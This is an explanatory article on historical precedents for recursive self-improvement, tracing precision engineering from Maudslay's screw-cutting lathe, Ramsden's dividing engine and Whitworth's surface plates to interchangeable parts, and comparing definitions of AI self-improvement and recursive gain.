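# Historical Precedents for Recursive Self-Improvement in Production Technology

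## What does it mean for a technology to improve the means of making itself?

In recursive self-improvement, a technology helps make a better version of itself, which then helps make a better one still. Most writing about it today concerns artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. The pattern is older than computers. Workshops used lathes to cut the parts of better lathes, and steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal. Engineers now use computers to design new computer chips. Forecasters study these cases for hints about how AI might develop, but they disagree about how much the comparisons can teach them.

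### Maudslay's screw-cutting lathe

A lathe spins a piece of wood or metal while a cutting tool shapes it. Around 1800 the London engineer Henry Maudslay built one for cutting screws. Until then, according to Science Museum Group's *Henry Maudslay's original screw-cutting lathe, c.1800*, workmen had made screws crudely by hand. The central part of Maudslay's machine was a long screw, called the lead screw, which gears connected to the spindle that turned the workpiece. As the workpiece turned, the lead screw moved the tool along it at a steady rate, and the tool cut a spiral groove. By changing the gears, Maudslay could cut threads of many different spacings from one lead screw. But wherever the lead screw's thread was too coarse, it moved the tool too far, and the new screw had the same fault.

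The process needed a first screw made some other way. In *On Originating Screws*, Holtzapffel thought the earliest makers probably glued a sloping strip of paper round an iron cylinder, cut along its edge with a knife or thin file, and enlarged the groove by hand. Maudslay's neater method, described in Science Museum Group's *Machine-Screw thread making tool, by Henry Maudslay*, used a tool with an inclined knife that cut its own spiral path round a rod of hardwood or soft metal. He then used these soft screws as temporary lead screws in his lathe to cut permanent ones in harder steel.

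Maudslay next had to make the copies more accurate than the originals. He turned the lead screw end for end, tried different parts of it, and linked two lead screws so that the tool followed the average of their motions. Holtzapffel reports in *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws* that he used these methods to make a brass screw about seven feet long that was less than a sixteenth of an inch off its intended length, an error of under one part in 1,300. Because he could measure that error, he could correct it with a lever whose arms were in the ratio of ten to one. He connected the tool to the lever and let the end of the long arm slide along a straight bar, set at a slight angle so that the lever drew the tool back a little as it travelled. To remove a full sixteenth of an inch, the bar had to be five eighths of an inch out of line over the whole length. The new screw was then closer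 to seven feet than the screw that had guided the tool, and could serve as the lead screw of a better lathe.

Lathes that copied a master screw go back to the 1480s, according to Battison's *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480*, so Maudslay did not invent the general arrangement. A machine able to copy its own key part can evidently exist for a very long time without setting off rapid improvement.

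The lathe is a machine tool, a powered machine that shapes metal by cutting it and is used to make other machines. Milling machines are another example. Maudslay turned the early lathe by hand, and a later one ran on steam. Accuracy, which is how closely a finished part matches its intended size and shape, improved from one screw to the next. It is expressed as the size of the error. The process formed a feedback loop, in which what a technology produces today becomes an input to producing it tomorrow.

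### Multiplying, improving and recursive improvement

This kind of feedback loop can have several different effects, and people who argue about self-improvement often confuse them.

*Multiplying* is making more of oneself. Suppose Maudslay's lathe cuts ten lead screws exactly as good as its own, and ten workshops build lathes around them. Eleven lathes can now cut lead screws, and their number may grow very fast, but they are no more accurate than the first. The engineer James Nasmyth, who became Maudslay's assistant in 1829, wrote in *James Nasmyth, Engineer* that the device that originated the screws was "the parent of a vast progeny of perfect screws", with descendants in every workshop that built first-class machinery. A good part of that achievement was multiplying. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the same distinction for software in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity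 via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). He counts a program as recursively improving only if it engineers a faster kind of memory, not if it merely buys more of the kind it already has.

*Improving* means making a better version, as Maudslay did with the corrected screw. One improvement does not guarantee another. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, applied to its own code. It might gain 20 per cent the first time, 3 per cent the second, and nothing after a few more rounds.

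*Recursive improvement* is making a version that is also better at making the next one. Yampolskiy describes such a system as one that "gets better at getting better". *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) covers AI systems that keep learning while in use. Its defining question is a useful first check: does a change that the system keeps alter how the next improvement comes about? A corrected screw affects later lathes if it is fitted into a lathe, but not if it is sold for use in a printing press.

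Altering the next improvement is still a loose requirement, since the alteration could be for the worse. Peter Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has given a stricter test. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, speaks of "recursive gain" when two conditions hold. The old version must really have helped to produce the new one, which an investigator can check by altering some part of the old version and seeing whether the production of the new one changes. And the next step must have become easier: either the new version needs less work than the old one for a comparable further improvement, or it achieves a bigger one from equal resources. If *w*ₜ is the least work that version *t* needs for an improvement of a given size, the condition on work is

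*w*ₜ₊₁ < *w*ₜ.

Recursive self-improvement, by this criterion, requires such gains to continue along a chain of versions, each helping to produce the next.

Much depends on what counts as "comparable." Suppose a lathe's lead screw is off by 16 thousandths of an inch, and a machinist needs thirty days to get from it a screw that is off by 8. Once the new screw is installed, ordinary copying is enough to reach 8 thousandths again, so Sunehag's comparison is with the next step of the same kind, here from 8 to 4. If that step takes twenty days, there has been recursive gain, but if it takes forty, the lathes are improving without it. Someone could object that going from 8 to 4 is a smaller step because it removes only half as many thousandths as going from 16 to 8. Sunehag's protocol requires the investigator to use one scale for the entire chain, which prevents switching partway but doesn't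 settle which scale to choose.

The work needed for a fixed step also cannot keep falling indefinitely. If halving the error takes thirty days at first, and each later halving takes at least one day, counted in whole days, the time can fall at most twenty-nine times. A longer run of recursive gains must include larger steps or a change in the information supplied from outside.

The test is hard to apply to real industries, because their improvements come from many workshops and seldom form a single line of descent. For such cases, Sunehag compares each advance with the same advance attempted without the earlier products. This comparison can show that the earlier products helped even where improvement has not become easier and there is no recursive gain. A machinist who inherits a good lathe may find the next correction far easier than it would have been with a bad one, but may still spend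 more effort on it than the previous generation spent on theirs, because the large, obvious errors have already been fixed.

Improvements can arrive sooner without any recursive gain, because more people are working on them or because machines have taken over hours of human labour. Sunehag therefore counts human and machine work separately. An improvement may need less human labour but more machine work, and if human labour was the bottleneck, the improvement arrives sooner even if it takes more work in total. Whether a loop keeps accelerating also depends on how much each round helps the next, compared with how much harder the next round is.

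### Weak and strong recursion

Who directs a technology's improvement is a separate question from whether that improvement gets easier. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy and works at OpenAI, uses the term *weak recursion* for a technology that serves as an input to better versions of itself while people direct the work. For example, smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys, and railways carried the materials for further railways. He uses *strong recursion* for a technology that plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself, which as far as he knows has never happened. Despite the name, Ball ranks weak recursion among the most powerful forces in the history of technology.

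Ball's distinction is independent of Sunehag's. Maudslay directed every step, so his lathe is a case of weak recursion, but it would also show recursive gain if each better lead screw made the next correction take less work. Conversely, an AI system that designed its successor with no human help would show strong recursion, but there would be no recursive gain if the successor faced a harder problem and each comparable step required more computing than the last.

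Writers define "recursive self-improvement" differently, so two people can agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether it has begun there. Yampolskiy uses "weak" and "strong" to distinguish improvement from recursive improvement, and calls the human-directed process "indirect". He doubts that the human-directed process is self-improvement at all, since the scientists doing the designing remain as they were. By that standard, Maudslay's work on the lathe was not self-improvement. A Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (2026), takes the opposite view that the "self" is purely structural and means only that the process feeds back into itself, so weak loops are arguably already at work in AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise allows the loop to run through a research arrangement of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, with no single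 program rewriting its own code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously. The technologist Ramez Naam observes that people apply the phrase even to AI that only makes human researchers more productive, and in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* he treats the runaway version as a further question.

The structural reading suits the historical cases better, because the stricter ones rule out all of them before anyone has looked at how they worked. Its drawback is that it groups a lathe with an AI researcher, despite at least one large difference between them. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky sorts the causes of progress into levels, from particular problems such as building a bridge, through knowledge and methods of discovery, up to the brain that does the thinking and the process that built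 that brain. Maudslay's work changed the tools and added to the knowledge, but it left his brain and his successors' brains as natural selection had made them. An AI system that redesigned AI systems would also be changing the kind of system that does the designing.

### Why forecasters look for precedents

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, which would leave human intelligence far behind and make the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make.

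The argument gives a direction and no speed. It needs a premise about how much design ability each gain in intelligence buys, and Yampolskiy notes that the philosopher David Chalmers, in a later version, had to assume that the two rise in proportion. If they do not, each machine may still design a better one while the improvements dwindle like those of the compiler. No one can settle the matter by fitting a curve to earlier intelligence explosions, since there have been none. *From AGI to ASI* lists the lack of any historical precedent for fitting forecasting models among the main uncertainties, and allows for outcomes from explosive growth to an early levelling off. Past feedback loops in production are partial substitutes, useful so far as their workings resemble the case in hand. Four questions put them on a common footing:

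1. What improved? In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the law and computer science professor Jonathan Zittrain pointed out that a chain of ever better AI systems needs some definition of "better", which the systems might themselves end up revising. For a lead screw the definition is an error in inches. Other technologies improved in cost, speed or sheer quantity, and a gain in one need not bring a gain in another.

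2. How much did that help the next round? A more accurate lead screw left Maudslay less to correct. To tell whether it also made the next correction cheaper, one would need the hours that each screw took him, and Holtzapffel says only that the seven-foot screw demanded great perseverance.

3. Who supplied the designs? Here it was Maudslay. The lathe held the tool steady and repeated its motion, while he thought of the yoked screws and the lever.

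4. What limited the pace? Maudslay and his friend Barton each made a 15-inch screw, by different methods, and the two agreed so exactly side by side that both men thought them perfect. In 1810 the instrument maker Edward Troughton examined the screws with a pair of microscopes of the sort that astronomers used for reading the scales on their instruments. He found them full of errors, with threads coarser in some places than in others and even irregular in their angle. Only then did Maudslay and Barton know that there was anything left to correct, and they went back to work, in the end successfully.

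## How can a machine make a more accurate machine?

Maudslay and Barton removed the faults that Troughton's microscopes had revealed in their screws, but they had no better lathe to do it with. All early precision work poses the same puzzle. A machine that copies its own parts should pass on their faults and add some of its own, so each generation of machines should be a little worse than the last. Precision was also low to begin with. *Machines to Make Machines* (Dudley, 2017) reports that at the beginning of the eighteenth century, metal was so hard to cut precisely that every nut and bolt was unique. *English and American Tool Builders* (Roe, 1916) describes a millwright of 1775 as working mainly with a hammer, a chisel and a file, and measuring with calipers and a wooden rule.

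Engineers made more accurate machines using both geometry and a great deal of handwork, and the mix differed from one machine to the next.

### Wilkinson's boring mill

James Watt's improved steam engine needed a cylinder in which a piston could slide without letting steam past, but for years Watt could not get one. He wrapped his piston in cork, oiled rags and old hats, but it still leaked. Roe reports that the diameter of one 18-inch cylinder varied by three eighths of an inch at the worst place. The engineer John Smeaton looked at the engine and concluded that neither the tools nor the workmen existed to make it precisely enough.

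Smeaton was in a position to know, since he had designed one of the best boring mills of the day, for the Carron ironworks in 1769. Its cutters sat round the edge of a head on the end of a long bar. The bar had no firm support at that end, so the head lay on the inside of the rough casting. As Science Museum Group's *Working model of Smeaton's boring mill, 1770* explains, the head's weight made it cut mainly along the bottom, and only the casting guided it. The head therefore followed any curve in the rough hole.

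John Wilkinson, an ironmaster who also bored cannon, devised a better arrangement in 1774. He ran a heavy, hollow bar through the cylinder and supported it in bearings at both ends, while chains held the cylinder still in a timber cradle. A water wheel turned the bar and the cutter head mounted on it, and a rod inside the bar pushed the head forward about a sixteenth of an inch per turn. The mill took two roughing cuts and then a finishing cut.

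A cutter on a turning bar stays the same distance from the axis all the way round, so it cuts a circle whatever the shape of the original hole. Each slice of the bore is round even if the bar is slightly bent, although a permanent bend makes the circles larger in some parts of the cylinder than in others, and a bar that sags under its own weight makes the whole bore droop in the middle. Roundness therefore required little accuracy from the bar, but straightness depended on it. Grace's Guide's *Early Boring Mills* says that accuracy depended on how true the bar was and how well the head fitted it. Science Museum Group's *Model, scale 1:12 of Bersham boring mill 1775* attributes the mill's success to rigidity.

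Wilkinson's mill could bore a cylinder much truer than the original casting, and truer than most of the mill's own parts. The timber frame and gears could be rough as long as the bar and its bearings were good. A workman can reach the outside of a bar to turn it, check it with a straight-edge and file down the high places. He has to do this only once for all the cylinders the bar will bore.

Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, wrote in 1776 that a 50-inch cylinder from Wilkinson "does not err the thickness of an old shilling in any part". Watt promised Smeaton a 72-inch cylinder that would be out by no more than the thickness of a thin sixpence. Isegoria's *How precision engineers created the modern world* puts the shilling's thickness at a tenth of an inch, which seems high for a silver coin. Even at that figure, the error was one part in 500 of the diameter, compared with one part in 48 for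 the leaking 18-inch cylinder. That accuracy was enough to make Watt's engine a commercial success.

The method had problems that a better bar could not fix. A heavy cylinder lying on its side bends slightly under its own weight and the pull of the clamps, and it changes shape again when the engine builders stand it upright. Vibration was another problem. Boulton and Watt first tried their own mill at Soho, near Birmingham, in December 1796. Their engineers spent nearly three years replacing gears with a worm drive and belts, and ordering a bigger bar, before they were satisfied. The rebuilt mill's first job, in October 1799, was a 64-inch cylinder, which took 27 and a half days.

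A small steam engine drove that mill, so by then engines were helping to make engines. But they supplied only power. The parts that guide a boring mill's cutters don't include a steam cylinder, so a better cylinder did not make the next mill more accurate.

### Ramsden's dividing engine

In the same years, the London instrument maker Jesse Ramsden worked to a far finer standard. Navigators measured the height of the sun and stars with octants and sextants, which needed scales marked in degrees and fractions of a degree. Ramsden built a machine to mark these scales. The Commissioners of Longitude, who rewarded improvements in navigation, paid him £615 for it on condition that he explained it in full, and they published his explanation in 1777.

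The machine had a horizontal metal wheel 45 inches across, with 2,160 teeth around its rim and a screw that engaged them. One turn of the screw moved the wheel by one tooth, or 600 arcseconds (a sixth of a degree). A dial on the screw divided each turn into 60 parts, so one division moved the wheel by 10 arcseconds. The operator fixed a sextant to the wheel, pressed a treadle to advance it by a set amount, and scratched a line.

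Ramsden's machine was only as accurate as the spacing of its teeth, and he had no other machine that could space them. *Ramsden's Machine*, a 1797 encyclopedia article that reprints his account, describes his procedure. He drew a circle on the rim and divided it by hand as exactly as he could, first into five parts, then each of those into three, and then by halving four times. This made 5 × 3 × 16 = 240 parts, each with room for nine teeth. Because he distrusted his divisions into five and three, he drew a second circle, divided it by halving alone, and could see no difference between the two.

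Ramsden then took a hardened screw with notches filed across its threads, so that it cut like a saw, and pressed it against the rim. He turned it nine times, released it, and reset it at the next mark, all the way round. Starting again at each of the 240 marks stopped errors from building up. If the rim was too large by one whole tooth, or 600 arcseconds, the error at each mark would be 2.5 arcseconds. After three circuits, he left the screw engaged and ran it round the wheel about 300 times without stopping. The screw gripped several teeth at once, and the group changed as it moved, so the teeth on either side of a misplaced one held the screw nearly in the right position while it cut the misplaced tooth down. He said that the inequalities "soon corrected themselves".

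A circle is an especially good subject for this treatment, because its total is known in advance. Write *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on for the error in each space between teeth. However badly anyone cuts them, the spaces add up to exactly 360 degrees, so

*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*₂₁₆₀ = 0.

The errors in the spaces around the circle add up to zero, so if the screw makes all the spaces equal, each error must be zero. Ramsden could therefore get a correct sixth of a degree without having one to copy. The hand-marked circle still mattered because averaging over a few teeth at a time quickly removes differences between neighbours but barely reduces an error that builds slowly over half the rim.

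Ramsden's first engine, finished in about 1766, made errors of up to three arcseconds, according to *Jesse Ramsden* in Grace's Guide. The claimed error of his second engine, from 1774, was less than one arcsecond, which is about a ten-thousandth of an inch at the rim of a 45-inch wheel.

Ramsden had also needed an accurate screw, and the lathe he made to cut it complicates the story of Maudslay's lathe. Roe had heard that Ramsden built a screw-cutting lathe with change wheels in 1775, but could find no description of it and concluded that if it existed, it had little influence. Ramsden had in fact described it in his pamphlet, *Description of an Engine for Dividing Mathematical Instruments*. A guide screw drew the cutter along a steel bar while gears turned the new screw. His wheel needed a thread about one part in a hundred coarser than that of his guide screw, so he put 200 teeth on one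 gear and 198 on the other. For each turn of the new screw, the guide screw made slightly more than one turn and moved the cutter that much further. Maudslay may not have known of the pamphlet, but the arrangement was public more than twenty years before he built his lathe in about 1800.

As far as anyone knows, Ramsden turned the great wheel with hand-held tools in a wooden lathe. The finished engine could divide a sextant in about half an hour, and he charged six shillings for the work. The Commissioners had also made him teach his methods to up to ten other makers. Grace's Guide says that, even with his detailed instructions, very few craftsmen had the skill and patience to build another. John Troughton built one in 1778. His younger brother Edward later found the faults in Maudslay's screws.

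### Averaging the errors of a screw

Maudslay worked on a larger scale and in stiffer materials. His first screw-cutting lathe, built a few years before 1800, ran on two triangular bars and needed a different lead screw for each thread spacing. The next had a solid cast-iron bed, one lead screw and 28 change wheels with 15 to 50 teeth. Both had a slide-rest, a carriage that clamps the cutting tool and moves it along guides, so the workman no longer had to steady it by hand. French books had pictured slide-rests long before, but Roe credits Maudslay with making them strong and well-proportioned enough to be useful. The Henry Ford's *Maudslay Production Lathe, circa 1800* describes a larger machine from his works as accurate to several thousandths of an inch.

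A stiff machine makes the same error every time, so the error can be corrected. If a lathe always cuts a thread slightly too coarse at one place, its owner can measure the fault and compensate for it, and the correction will hold for every later screw. When a hand-held tool wanders, it wanders differently in each piece, so there is no consistent error to correct.

The finest screw that Roe mentions from Maudslay's lathes was five feet long and had 50 threads to the inch. Its nut was twelve inches long and so engaged 600 threads at once. In the ideal case such a nut takes up the average position of all the threads it touches. If *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are their errors, the nut is out by

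(*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₆₀₀) / 600.

When a nut averages over 600 threads, a single thread that is six thousandths of an inch out of place moves it by only a hundred-thousandth. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, their average would typically be about 24 times (the square root of 600) smaller than a single error. The reduction is smaller in real screws, because neighbouring threads tend to err in the same direction and a new nut bears hardest on the threads that stick out most. Maudslay's yoked lead screws also worked by averaging errors. If one screw is ahead by six thousandths at some point and the other is behind by two, the tool between them is ahead by two.

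Averaging cannot remove an error that all the threads share. If every thread is too coarse by one part in a thousand, so is their average, and so is every screw copied from it. When a circle is divided, the last division must meet the first, which reveals any error in the total, but a straight screw has no such check. Maudslay's seven-foot screw therefore still needed his correcting lever after the averaging.

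A good screw is also a measuring instrument. In his private workshop, Maudslay kept a bench micrometer about 16 inches long, with two flat jaws that a screw moved together. A disk on the screw had a hundred divisions, and Nasmyth remembered it as showing differences of a thousandth of an inch. Maudslay called the micrometer "The Lord Chancellor", presumably because there was no appeal from it. Lathes made the screw, the screw measured the work, and the measurements showed what still needed correcting. This feedback loop was part of a wider one, because Maudslay's five-foot screw was used mainly to divide scales for astronomical and other fine instruments, the trade whose microscopes had revealed his errors.

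### Three plates

A slide-rest moves in a straight line only if its guides are straight and flat, and flat surfaces were harder to make than round ones. Joseph Whitworth, who joined Maudslay's works in 1825, described the usual practice as planing two surfaces and then grinding them together. Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth* quotes him recalling that "they were never true." He gave up grinding and scraped instead. He spread a thin layer of colour on one plate and rubbed another over it. The colour rubbed off onto the high places, and he scraped these down by hand, a little at a time, until the colour spread evenly.

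Two plates that fit each other perfectly may still not be flat, however. Let *a* be the height of the middle of plate A above the level of its edges, so that *a* is positive for a domed plate, negative for a hollow one and zero for a flat one. Define *b* and *c* in the same way for plates B and C. If B lies face down on A, they touch everywhere only when any dome in one fills an equal hollow in the other:

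*a* = −*b*.

A pair of flat plates passes this test. So does a pair in which A is domed by five thousandths of an inch and B is hollow by five, and the colour will look exactly the same. Now bring in plate C, and require every pair to fit:

*a* = −*b*, *b* = −*c*, *a* = −*c*.

The first two equations give *a* = *c*, and the third gives *a* = −*c*. Both can hold only if *c* is zero, and then *a* and *b* are zero as well. In workshop terms, a dome fits a hollow, but any three curved plates include at least two domes or two hollows, and those two cannot fit each other.

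The equations describe the finished plates, but a workman also needs a routine for making them. Holtzapffel gives one for straight-edges in *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates*, and it works for plates too. Suppose A is hollow by 8 thousandths and B is domed by 8, so that they fit. The workman makes C to fit A, which leaves C domed by 8, like B. When he puts B and C together, they touch in the middle and leave a gap of 16 thousandths at the ends, twice the error in either. He then takes down the middle of both as equally as he can. Say he takes 9 from B and 7 from C. They now fit, with B hollow by 1 and C domed by 1. He alters A to fit B, which makes A domed by 1, then tries A against C and sees a gap of 2.

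The remaining error came from the workman's uneven division of the scraping between the pieces, not from how crooked they were at first, so a man with poor tools could still make a good straight-edge. Holtzapffel thought three or four rounds would make wooden straight-edges as true as a joiner's plane could get them. The workman then rubbed the wood with red chalk and used it to mark the high places on three steel straight-edges. When the wood was no longer sensitive enough for this, he repeated the routine with the steel ones, testing them against one another and using finer files.

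The work was slower for plates, which have to be accurate in every direction. *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers* recommends using a paper screen, with a candle behind it at night, to reduce the glare from the metal so that the workman could see the small patches of colour.

### Why the plates must turn

The three equations contain a hidden assumption. They compare the middle of one plate with the middle of another, which is fair for a dome or a hollow. Away from the middle, turning a plate face down swaps its left and right sides. If *x* is the distance to the right of the centre and *y* the distance above it, then closing B onto A like the cover of a book brings the point (−*x*, *y*) of B against the point (*x*, *y*) of A. The condition for a fit is really

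*a*(*x*, *y*) + *b*(−*x*, *y*) = 0.

Comparing three plates in pairs can miss a twist, in which two opposite corners of a plate are high and the other two are low. The height of a twisted plate can be written as *kxy*, where *k* is the strength of the twist. If all three plates have the same twist, every pair gives *kxy* + *k*(−*x*)*y* = 0, so they fit together perfectly even though none is flat. Ash demonstrates this in *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces* with three squares of paper. Each square has an H for high at its top left and bottom right corners, and an L for low at the other two. When any two squares are closed together like the pages of a book, every H lands on an L.

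Giving one plate a quarter turn before trying the fit reveals a twist. The plate's high and low corners change places, so high corners meet high corners and the colour shows at only two corners. A half turn does not work, because a twisted plate has the same shape after it. Sliding one plate across the other does not work either, because the upper plate tilts slightly and settles into a new fit.

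Some surfaces that aren't flat can pass the quarter-turn test, though Ash suspected that none could. A plate with four high places and four low ones alternating round its edge passes because a quarter turn moves each high place to where another was. An eighth of a turn reveals the error, so a careful workman tries several angles. CircuitousRoot, a website that collects old machine-shop methods, calls the bare argument from three matching plates an oversimplification and refers readers to a book-length treatment by the toolmaker Wayne Moore.

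It is uncertain who first used three plates. According to Whitworth's obituary, he worked out the method in his lodgings after an older workman at the next bench told him he knew nothing about it. But Nasmyth remembered sets of three in daily use on Maudslay's benches and called the method a very old mechanical "dodge". Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box* also describes Whitworth as following Maudslay. Nasmyth arrived at Maudslay's in 1829, four years after Whitworth, so what he saw there does not show that the workshop used the method before Whitworth did. Whitworth certainly made the method more exact by scraping throughout, whereas Maudslay's men rubbed the plates together and scraped only at the end, and he made it widely known with a paper in 1840.

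Only the first plates had to be made this way. According to *The testing of plane surfaces*, making three together is the only way to originate a true plane, but any one of the three can then serve as the pattern for more. In the terms used earlier, the three-plate method improves accuracy, and copying only multiplies the number of accurate plates.

The idea is still in use. *Robots That Generate Planarity Through Geometry* (2026) describes a linkage designed to move in a flat plane, which its builders improve without measuring anything. They copy the length of one arbitrary rod to make others roughly two, three or more times as long, then try to join the rods into closed loops. The loops close only if the lengths are right, so the builders use the gaps to work out what to adjust. One round cut the linkage's "kinematic sensitivity" (lower is better) from 0.392 to about 0.077.

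### Measuring by touch

Flat plates allowed Whitworth to build a better measuring machine. According to his obituary, a workman at the time had done well if a shaft was accurate to a thirty-second of an inch, about the smallest difference the eye could usually distinguish. Whitworth relied on touch instead. When two plugs that look identical differ by a five-thousandth of an inch, even a child can tell which is smaller by pushing each into the same hole.

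His machine put a number on the difference. It held a steel bar between two parallel flat faces, one of which a screw could move. The screw had 20 threads to the inch and carried a large wheel with 500 divisions, so one division moved the face by

1/20 × 1/500 = 1/10,000 of an inch.

That was enough to decide whether the bar stayed put or dropped. Some of his machines are said to have detected differences of less than a millionth of an inch, though this does not mean that anyone knew a bar's length to a millionth. An 1877 book by T. M. Goodeve and C. P. B. Shelley, quoted in the Royal Society's *Millionth measuring machine*, called the machine one "for comparison" more than for simple measurement, and considered it best suited to copying standards of length. A workshop can originate a flat surface or an exact sixth of a degree without outside help, but it has to bring in a copy of the inch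 because the inch is set by agreement.

Whitworth gave his men gauges that differed by a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of an inch, and work that previously only he and a few others could have judged became routine. He also pressed for standard screw threads, and good gauges helped greatly with these.

### Did each step make the next one easier?

Whitworth recognized the feedback loop in his 1840 paper, observing that the lathe and the planing machine are used to make all other machines and are "continually reproducing surfaces similar to their own". A planing machine with flatter slides produced flatter work. Whitworth began scraping with surfaces as accurate as the planing tool could make them, so a later workman with a better planing machine would have had less metal to scrape away to match the accuracy of Whitworth's first plates.

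Reaching an old standard more cheaply is not in itself recursive gain. Sunehag's test concerns the next improvement, and there is little evidence about that. Nobody seems to have recorded how long Whitworth spent on his first three plates, or how long his successors took to better them. Ramsden's two engines are the closest to a timed pair. He built them about eight years apart, and the error fell from three arcseconds to one. But a single interval cannot show a trend, and Ramsden was also running a business during those years.

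These machines also depended on one another less than the usual order of telling suggests. Ramsden finished his second engine within a year or so of Wilkinson's mill, and he did not need the mill to build it. The connection between Maudslay and Whitworth is much firmer, but a good part of it came from people passing on what they knew. Joseph Bramah, a London lockmaker, trained Maudslay. Maudslay employed Joseph Clement, Richard Roberts, Nasmyth and Whitworth, and Whitworth also worked for Clement. Roe attributes the speed of progress to this "cumulative experience" and to new demand for accurate tools from textile mills, steam engines and railways. Either could have brought improvements sooner without any recursive gain, since demand put more people to work on the problem and training spared them from rediscovering what their masters knew.

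People also continued to do the most delicate work by hand. Maudslay was famous for his skill with an 18-inch file. Planing machines took over the heavy cutting, but a worker still had to bring the surface from nearly flat to flat with a scraper and marking colour. According to CircuitousRoot, the finest machine slideways have been finished this way ever since.

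## How did standard parts and machines carry improvements between industries?

A workshop that makes lathes needs only a few for itself. If Maudslay had kept every improvement in his own shop, he would have had little income and few new problems to solve. Customers supplied both, as when a gunmaker who needed thousands of similar parts paid a toolmaker for a machine to cut them. The toolmaker could then use the new machine in his own shop and sell it to others, including other toolmakers. Thomson (2010), in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, notes that firms in most industries bought little from one another, but toolmakers bought from their rivals because few of them built every type of machine they needed.

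Improvements therefore returned to toolmaking by way of guns, sewing machines or bicycles, and without the right customers they might not return at all.

### The Portsmouth block mills

Sailing ships ran their ropes through wooden pulley blocks. Nelson's *Victory* needed over a thousand, according to Science Museum Group's *Shaping machine, yard No. 1906*, and during the Napoleonic Wars the Royal Navy bought about 100,000 a year. The engineer Marc Isambard Brunel designed a set of machines to make the blocks at Portsmouth dockyard. Each machine did one job, and workers passed each block from one machine to the next. Maudslay built the machines, and Grace's Guide says they bore little resemblance to the wooden-framed ones in Brunel's patent.

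The dockyard had 45 machines of 22 types. It installed the first in January 1803, and by September 1807 they could meet the Navy's entire demand. They made 130,000 blocks in 1808. Linda Hall Library's *Henry Maudslay* says that ten unskilled operators could do work that had taken about a hundred skilled men, which would be about 13,000 blocks a year for each operator. The real saving in labor was probably smaller, because the old blocks were not all handmade. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Block-Machinery*, from 1823, describes a Southampton manufacturer who had supplied nearly all the Navy's blocks using water-powered machinery.

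The Navy's investment in Brunel's block machinery still paid off quickly. Besant's *Portsmouth Dockyard from Germs to Warships* puts the cost of Brunel's services and machinery at £17,663, which the Navy recovered in three years. Chest of Books' *Block Machinery* puts the total cost, including the buildings, steam engine and interest, at about £53,000, which was recovered in four years.

Yet British industry largely ignored the system for the next fifty years, which the Science Museum Group calls perhaps the greatest puzzle about it. Part of the explanation may be that the Navy had no reason to order better machines. It already had all it needed, and they lasted for over a century. Besant gives the highest output as 140,000 blocks, in 1854, hardly more than in 1808. The machines also shaped wooden blocks, so they could do little to help anyone build a lathe.

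### Interchangeable parts, from Blanc to Hall

A musket's firing mechanism, called the lock, was a harder problem than a pulley block because its small metal parts had to work closely together. Gunsmiths filed each part until it fit the parts around it, so a part from one lock would rarely fit another. Soldiers wanted interchangeable parts, made so nearly alike that any one would fit any assembly without hand fitting.

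The French artillery had already begun to check its cannonballs with pairs of ring gauges. A good ball had to pass through the larger ring and stop at the smaller one. Under the protection of the head of the artillery, the gunsmith Honoré Blanc made the parts of musket locks to match a model, using gauges and filing guides. In July 1785 Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, visited Blanc's workshop in the dungeon at Vincennes. Jefferson reported that he had assembled several locks himself from the mixed parts of fifty, and that the parts fitted perfectly. Blanc expected to need two or three years before he could produce the locks in quantity.

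Blanc needed much longer. *Engineering the Revolution*, a London Review of Books review of Ken Alder's history of French arms-making, says that his factory at Roanne was producing 10,000 locks a year at the start of the nineteenth century, though the work still involved a good deal of filing. Open University's *Introducing engineering* says the locks cost up to 30 per cent more than ordinary ones. Napoleon's head of artillery, Gassendi, thought interchangeability impractical and socially dangerous, and staged tests in which as few as 3 per cent of the locks were interchangeable. The factory closed in 1807, twenty-two years after Jefferson's visit.

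Gassendi may have been unfair, but a result like his does not require bad workmanship throughout. Suppose that a lock has ten parts and that a part picked at random fits seven times out of ten. The chance that all ten fit is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028,

or about 3 locks in a hundred. For 95 locks in a hundred to go together, each part must fit about 995 times in a thousand. A workshop can therefore improve its parts a great deal and still need a man with a file at the end of the bench.

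In the United States, Eli Whitney, the inventor of the cotton gin, was long credited with solving the problem of interchangeable parts. According to American Heritage's *Eli Whitney's Other Talent* (2025), he escaped bankruptcy in 1798 with a government contract, and an advance, for 10,000 muskets. He promised them by September 1800 and delivered the last in January 1809. In 1801 he showed President Adams and Jefferson a set of locks whose parts seemed interchangeable. But researchers who tested his surviving guns found that some of the parts were not even approximately interchangeable, and many carried marks needed only if each part belonged to a particular gun. The historian Merritt Roe Smith concludes that Whitney specially prepared the locks for the demonstration. Smith told BackStory's *Fake It Until You Make It* that interchangeability took about forty years to work out in the United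 States, and that Whitney promoted it but never achieved it.

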